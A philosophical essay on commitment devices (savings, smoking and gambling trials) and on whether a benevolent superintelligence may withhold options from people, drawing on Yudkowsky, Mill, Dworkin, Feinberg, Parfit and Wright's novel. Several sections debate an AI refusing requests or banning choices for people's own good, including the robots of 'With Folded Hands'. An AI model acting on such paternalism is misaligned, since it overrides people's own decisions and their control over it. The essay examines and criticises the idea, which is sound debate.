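A commenter on *Harmful Options* hoped that people could at least trust themselves to limit their own options. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be simple if people always knew when they could trust themselves. Trials of commitment devices, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices, show how often people know this.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had set, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who refused it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed less patience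 about immediate rewards than about distant ones were more likely to sign up, so at least some people seem to have recognised their own weakness.

Fewer people accepted a harsher contract. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account into which they paid their own money for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine, and anyone who failed lost the money to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, the contract raised the signers' chance of passing by about 30 percentage points, a large effect for smoking cessation. Some of those who refused may not have wanted to quit, and others may have thought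 they could manage without the contract or expected to fail and lose their money.

Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) raises a more serious problem. She offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings contract that required regular payments and let them choose their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data suggest that many had set it too low to make themselves keep up the payments. People who seemed fully aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign at all, perhaps because they realised the contract was too weak for them.

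For many of the defaulters, the commitment device was itself a harmful option. They foresaw that they would be tempted but underestimated how strongly, so they both lapsed and were fined. Gandhi could make the same mistake with his Schelling fence, since the threat of losing his possessions works only if he cares about them enough to stop taking pills.

### Betting by phone

Gambling gives a better idea of what happens when a temptation is always within reach. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. States then legalised it at different times, many of them allowing bets by phone, so researchers could compare households in states that had legalised it with those in states that had not yet.

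Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, used records of household transactions to study the legalisation of sports betting. After legalisation, the number of people betting and the frequency of their bets kept rising. Households paid for the bets by saving and investing less, rather than by cutting back on other gambling or ordinary spending. The damage was concentrated among households already short of money, whose credit card debt rose and who overdrew their accounts more often.

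Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, found that average credit scores fell by only about 0.3 per cent in states that legalised betting, but that average includes the many people who never bet. Bankruptcies and debts sent to collection agencies also rose. The effects were substantially larger in states that allowed online betting.

The timing of legalisation wasn't random, so other differences between states could account for some of this. Legalisation also brought heavy advertising and free bets along with easier access. This makes it a closer match for a devil's offer, since companies were pressing the temptation on people, but the studies can't show what access alone would have done. The continuing rise in betting suggests that people don't quickly learn to resist, although new gamblers may account for much of it.

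Many countries let gamblers ban themselves. Sweden opened a national register in 2019, and every licensed company must turn away anyone on it. This resembles the Werewolf Contract in Wright's novel, except that nobody may use force. In a Swedish survey, Håkansson and Henzel (2020) found that more than a third of respondents who had used the register had gambled during their ban. The survey relied on self-reports from a small number of users and can't show how much they would have gambled without the ban. Still, a register can't stop people from using unlicensed companies, so it works best for someone who needs only a delay or an obstacle.

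### Irreversible changes

No study has tested how people choose when they can permanently alter their own desires or judgment. A gambler who loses a month's wages can still regret it and join a self-exclusion register the next day, and a smoker who fails one test can try to quit again. Someone who has deleted the wish to recover may never look for help, so a remedy that people usually use after getting into trouble would come too late.

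People might also take more care over a single grave decision than over a bet, so neither betting losses nor savings defaults are a sound basis for estimating the yearly risk of a ruinous lapse, which the earlier calculations needed. John's finding is the most likely to apply, because it concerns people who knew they would be tempted and took precautions, but misjudged how strong those precautions had to be. If they made the same mistake with an irreversible change, they could not set a higher penalty next time.

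## Who may withhold an option: a wiser agent or one's earlier self

People who know they will be tempted still misjudge how much protection they need, as the savers in John's trial did. Perhaps someone else should judge for them. Near the end of "Devil's Offers", Yudkowsky says he is ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence "may not offer certain choices". Some of his readers preferred that the person's earlier self restrict the choices through a contract.

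### The argument from trust

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) presents the view he later gave up. He imagined a superintelligence acting as a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would let people do as they liked unless they tried to harm one another. Someone who tried to turn their own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like an error message. The Sysop would offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading (moving their mind into a computer) with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and they could stay for a while to think about it. Yudkowsky called this only his personal guess about what a friendly AI would decide to do. Much like the law of the Golden Oecumene, the scheme doesn't protect people from themselves.

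In "Devil's Offers", Yudkowsky says he held this view partly because he dreaded what other people would say if he defended superintelligent paternalism, which itself didn't frighten him much. So he told them that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions, and managed to believe it himself. That is a bad reason for holding a view, but it doesn't make the view false, so he still needs an argument against it.

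Driving may only make the acquaintance who is afraid to fly feel safer. If so, Yudkowsky suggests, a superintelligence may not be helping him by offering that option. This argument works if the man mainly wants to arrive alive. But if he would knowingly accept some extra danger to avoid five hours of terror, driving may be right for him, and accident statistics can't show otherwise.

The other argument is that people learnt to distrust authority from human governments. Officials are as foolish as the people they govern, suffer less from their mistakes, and have brains that power can corrupt. A superintelligence need not share these faults, so people may trust it too little. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and need not exist in other minds. He used the point to defend letting a friendly machine acquire great power, and in 2008 to defend letting it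 refuse requests.

This depends on the machine being benevolent and knowing better. Yudkowsky accepts that people shouldn't trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy, especially one weak enough to need their goodwill. But he assumes that a superintelligence that didn't care about people would take them apart for raw materials, so one that leaves people alive and refuses them an option is probably benevolent.

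A machine might also care about only some of what matters. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but care nothing for their liberty. He thought careless designers were unlikely to get even that far and would mostly just kill everyone. If they did get that far, though, his argument from trust would be dangerous, because the robots would refuse people many options for their own good, and anyone who had accepted the argument would have no grounds for complaint.

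### Whether declining to offer is paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force to stop people harming others, but never just for their own good. One of his reasons was that people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about the outcome, so outsiders who interfere will probably get it wrong. Yudkowsky's assumption of a wise and benevolent machine removes this reason. Mill also argued that people develop judgment only by using it, and that a way of life is worth more to someone who has chosen it. That argument would still apply even if a machine always knew best. Yudkowsky accepts something similar, since he designed the difficulty lock to keep people working things out for themselves.

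Mill made an exception for people who try to sell themselves into slavery. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end it. Surgery that destroys the ability to choose looks closely parallel, but it needs a different remedy. Mill only wanted the law to treat the sale as void, so that the would-be slave could walk away. Voiding an agreement to have brain surgery wouldn't help once the surgery was complete, so protecting the patient means stopping the surgeon beforehand.

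Gerald Dworkin went further in *Paternalism* (1972), arguing that rational people who know they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed would agree in advance to some limits, as a kind of insurance. The case is strongest when people face an irreversible decision, are under great psychological pressure, or don't properly understand the danger. Helion's rash adult could meet all three conditions. Dworkin also put the burden of proof on whoever imposes the limit and required them to use the least restrictive means that works, which would favour a waiting period over a ban on textbooks.

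Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that aren't truly voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices. Ignorance, drugs or severe distress, for example, can make a choice less than voluntary, and soft paternalism allows a short delay to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism but accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that it really counted as paternalism. Yudkowsky's appeal to human bias is a reason for soft paternalism. The difficulty lock goes further, because it would also stop a calm, well-informed adult from buying the surgery.

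Yudkowsky could reply that a machine that declines to offer something isn't interfering with anyone. A bartender who refuses a customer another drink leaves them free to try the bar next door. But a singleton, which has final control over the world, could also stop everyone else from selling the surgery and ban the textbooks, which would restrict people's liberty by any ordinary standard. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that even a plain refusal to help can be paternalistic, if the helper refuses because they think they know better about something that is the other person's to decide. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would refuse for this reason. It might still be right to refuse, but it would have to meet a burden of proof like Dworkin's.

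### What people decide and what they want

Refusing someone an option can still serve what they want. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, roughly what he would choose if he knew more. In a similar case from Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river.

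A helper who knows where the diamond is must still decide how to help Fred. Yudkowsky lists several possibilities, including advising Fred, opening both boxes so he can see, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and destroying box A with a flamethrower. A helper could also let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. Destroying box A withholds an option, while opening both boxes would get Fred his diamond just as well and leave the choice to him. Mill likewise thought that if the bridge was merely risky, the bystander should warn the man and then let him cross.

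If Fred hears the warning and ignores it, Yudkowsky thinks other humans should respect his choice, because people are bad at working out what others really want and too eager to run their lives. He applies a different rule to superhuman helpers. If someone gave Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". So by 2004 he had already moved a long way from offering people choices and doing as they asked.

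Self-modification complicates the example. One might think box A fails Fred because he will be disappointed when he opens it, or because he would have chosen box B if he had known. These reasons normally go together, but surgery can remove a person's ability to feel disappointed. A helper who looked only for future regret would then approve the operation, so the helper has to ask what the person wanted beforehand and would have chosen with full knowledge.

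Full knowledge may not stop someone from choosing a life of permanent bliss, because they could understand exactly what they would give up and still want it. Yudkowsky therefore also asks what people would want if they thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He admits that the answer may be hard to explain to the actual person, and the harder it is to explain, the less it looks like that person's consent. He also wanted the machine to work from the combined volition of humankind, because a collective arrangement could later hand decisions to individuals, but an individual arrangement could never return them to the collective. Under the combined volition, a person might lose an option that their own wiser self would have kept.

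### Disagreeing with the machine

Robin Hanson objected that this kind of argument silences disagreement. He asked why anyone should try to work out what the machine would choose in difficult moral cases if the answer is always "how dare you disagree with it". He added that if Yudkowsky's moral intuitions about such cases would influence the design, everyone else had good reason to worry about how far to trust those intuitions.

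Yudkowsky replied that concrete guesses about a good future helped counter the impression that he wanted to create "a God to rule us all", since his more abstract writing didn't hold people's attention as well. He also thought people asked too little of the future. These reasons explain why he discusses such cases, but not what people should do when they think the machine is wrong.

His 2004 essay handles this better. Its rough safety rule is that nobody should trust anything, including a moral principle, until they see that it works better than they do. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine took over and answer only yes or no. He worries that the judge might reject a good future for being strange, just as many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. The judge would still let human disagreement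 have some effect at the one point when people could act on it, but wouldn't help someone who objected to a refusal a thousand years later.

### Rules that apply to everyone

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), another post in the Fun Theory series, Yudkowsky looks for a form of help that leaves people in charge of their lives. He imagines an AI that wants a person to make at least \$1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn \$999,750 by themselves, so it gives them \$250. They seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money. But if they had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given them the whole million.

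Suppose the person earns $e$ dollars. This AI ensures that they end up with $\max(e,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$, so their work makes no difference to the total unless they earn more than a million. A second AI gives them a million whatever they do, so they end up with $e + 1{,}000{,}000$. The second AI is more generous but interferes less, because every dollar they earn adds a dollar to their total. One commenter objected that the person's choices matter under the first AI too, since the person still chooses between a life of work and a life of idleness. That is true, but someone who worked to become rich would still end up no richer for it.

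The same problem arises when a machine withholds options. A guardian that watched each person and removed only the choices they were about to get wrong would do little visible damage, but it would determine the outcome much as the first AI does. *Free to Optimize* instead proposes a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. Yudkowsky again uses gravity as his model, this time because nobody prays to it for exceptions. He also cites the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people plan. A commenter made the same point about unemployment benefits, preferring a fixed weekly payment to one set by an official who decides how much would be good for each claimant.

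Another commenter doubted that rules protecting people from complicated harms could be simple. Yudkowsky answered that the rules have to be comprehensible, but the process that produces them does not. A uniform rule treats careful and reckless people alike, so it will sometimes deny an option to someone who would have used it well. Making exceptions for such people would bring back the individual meddling that the rule is meant to avoid.

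People also wouldn't accept such a rule as readily as they accept gravity, because they would know that somebody had chosen it. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, objected that if a future society forbade something, its members would know the ban was "somebody's fault". She didn't mind other people living by their own strength, but didn't want anyone to force her to. She wrote that she likes to use tools and doesn't want to eat bugs for fifty years while she works out how to fire ceramics so that she can cook.

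Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments on Alicorn's post that Fun Theory was never a set of rules for an AI to enforce. He thought the series taught readers to notice the flaws in proposed utopias, which gave them a reason not to write such rules by hand. In his view, designers should instead give an AI a way to work out what the rules should be. "Devil's Offers" supports this reading, since Yudkowsky says there that he would rather not have to order the world by his own "childish wisdom". Nesov's reply addresses the fear that everyone would have to live by Yudkowsky's tastes. However, the process could still produce a rule Alicorn hated, and its designers would be at fault for how they had designed it.

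### The Werewolf Contract

The economist James Miller thought Wright's characters already had a remedy that didn't require a wiser ruler. They could sign a Werewolf Contract, after which one moment of weakness would no longer be enough to betray them. Another commenter added that a single decision could protect against every later lapse.

A guardian who stopped 99 lapses out of 100 would cut the 63 per cent chance of ruin over ten thousand years, calculated earlier, to about 1 per cent. But the guardian would have to stay reliable for that whole time and never abuse the power to use force.

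Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a later one, and whether the past self knows better. For example, could a Christian sign a contract that let the Church convert them back if they ever lost their faith? If the law forbids some of these contracts, lawmakers are already judging which states of mind are bad, and someone will ask why they don't ban those states directly.

He also thought that many people who needed the contract would refuse to sign it. In Wright's novel, Phaethon asks whether his father, Helion, is suggesting that he sign one. Helion denies it, but says that many eminent people have done so and that nobody else need know. When Phaethon asks whether Helion is thinking of signing one himself, Helion only glares at him with "haughty pride". Yudkowsky thought it cruel to punish such ordinary foolishness with a ruined mind. He asked why Phaethon should have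 to choose between his pride and his safety, and why a society that protected him without a contract until he was 75 should not do so until he was 750.

Miller agreed that past selves shouldn't generally control later ones, but said the contract was for temporary irrationality. He expected to have one bad hour in an endless life, when he could do himself great harm. He wanted a guardian instead of a list of forbidden acts because nobody could foresee every dangerous combination of circumstances and states of mind, while a guardian could wait and see what actually happened. He also conceded that many people alive today would badly harm themselves in Wright's world, and that he would prefer the Sophotechs to exercise some paternalism there.

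This is a good answer for someone in an hour of rage, and it fits Feinberg's soft paternalism. It doesn't cover a Christian who loses their faith after ten years of reading, because that person has changed their mind. But the guardian decides whether the signer has had a temporary lapse or a real change of mind, and a devout signer might appoint a priest who regards every doubt as a lapse.

The protection also depends on whether the signer can cancel the contract. One commenter believed that they always could, which would make it nearly useless against a sudden impulse. The novel's definition of the contract gives no rule for cancelling it. Its formal name, "A Confessed Judgment of Conditional Mental Incompetence and Appointment of Guardian", suggests that the signer agrees in advance to count as legally incompetent under certain conditions. On that reading, they couldn't cancel during a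 lapse but might be able to while sane. If so, they could still calmly plan their own ruin, which is presumably what Phaethon means by the freedom to make his own mistakes.

Helion tells Phaethon a story that shows both the need for such a contract and a danger in it. Helion and his closest friend, Hyacinth, once exchanged personalities for a year and a day. Afterwards, both believed they were Helion and claimed his property. The Hortators ruled that Hyacinth was the copy, so he rewrote his memory to believe he had won. To pay for the illusion, he sold his body, his seven backup copies and eventually parts of his intelligence, until he died, still thinking he was rich and happy. Erasing a section of his memory would have cured him in moments, but the Sophotechs wouldn't allow it without his permission, and he had made himself unable to listen to anyone who explained why he should give it.

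A Werewolf Contract signed before the exchange could have given that permission. But Hyacinth would probably have appointed his best friend, Helion, as guardian, and Helion was also his rival for the estate. Helion would then have had the right to erase the memories on which Hyacinth's claim depended.

### When the earlier self is wrong

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a change of values rather than a lapse. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the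 document.

Many readers will want her to refuse, partly because they prefer the young man's ideals. But a young landowner who feared becoming generous could use the same arrangement to keep himself from ever giving anything away, and his wife would have made the same promise. The nobleman's request also looks nothing like one of Miller's lapses, since he may have thought about it for years. To decide whether to keep her promise, the wife has to judge which of his two sets of values is better, or treat the promise as binding either way. Yudkowsky's question about the Christian raises the same difficulty.

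Orpheus altered his brain to fix his values for good, so he does not need a guardian or a wife to enforce them. In the novel, he opened the first bank for recorded minds, which made it possible for people to live for ever, so any mistake in his values could last as long as he does. The nobleman's wife can at least listen to the older man and change her mind. Orpheus could presumably have the alteration reversed, but it ensures that he will never want to.
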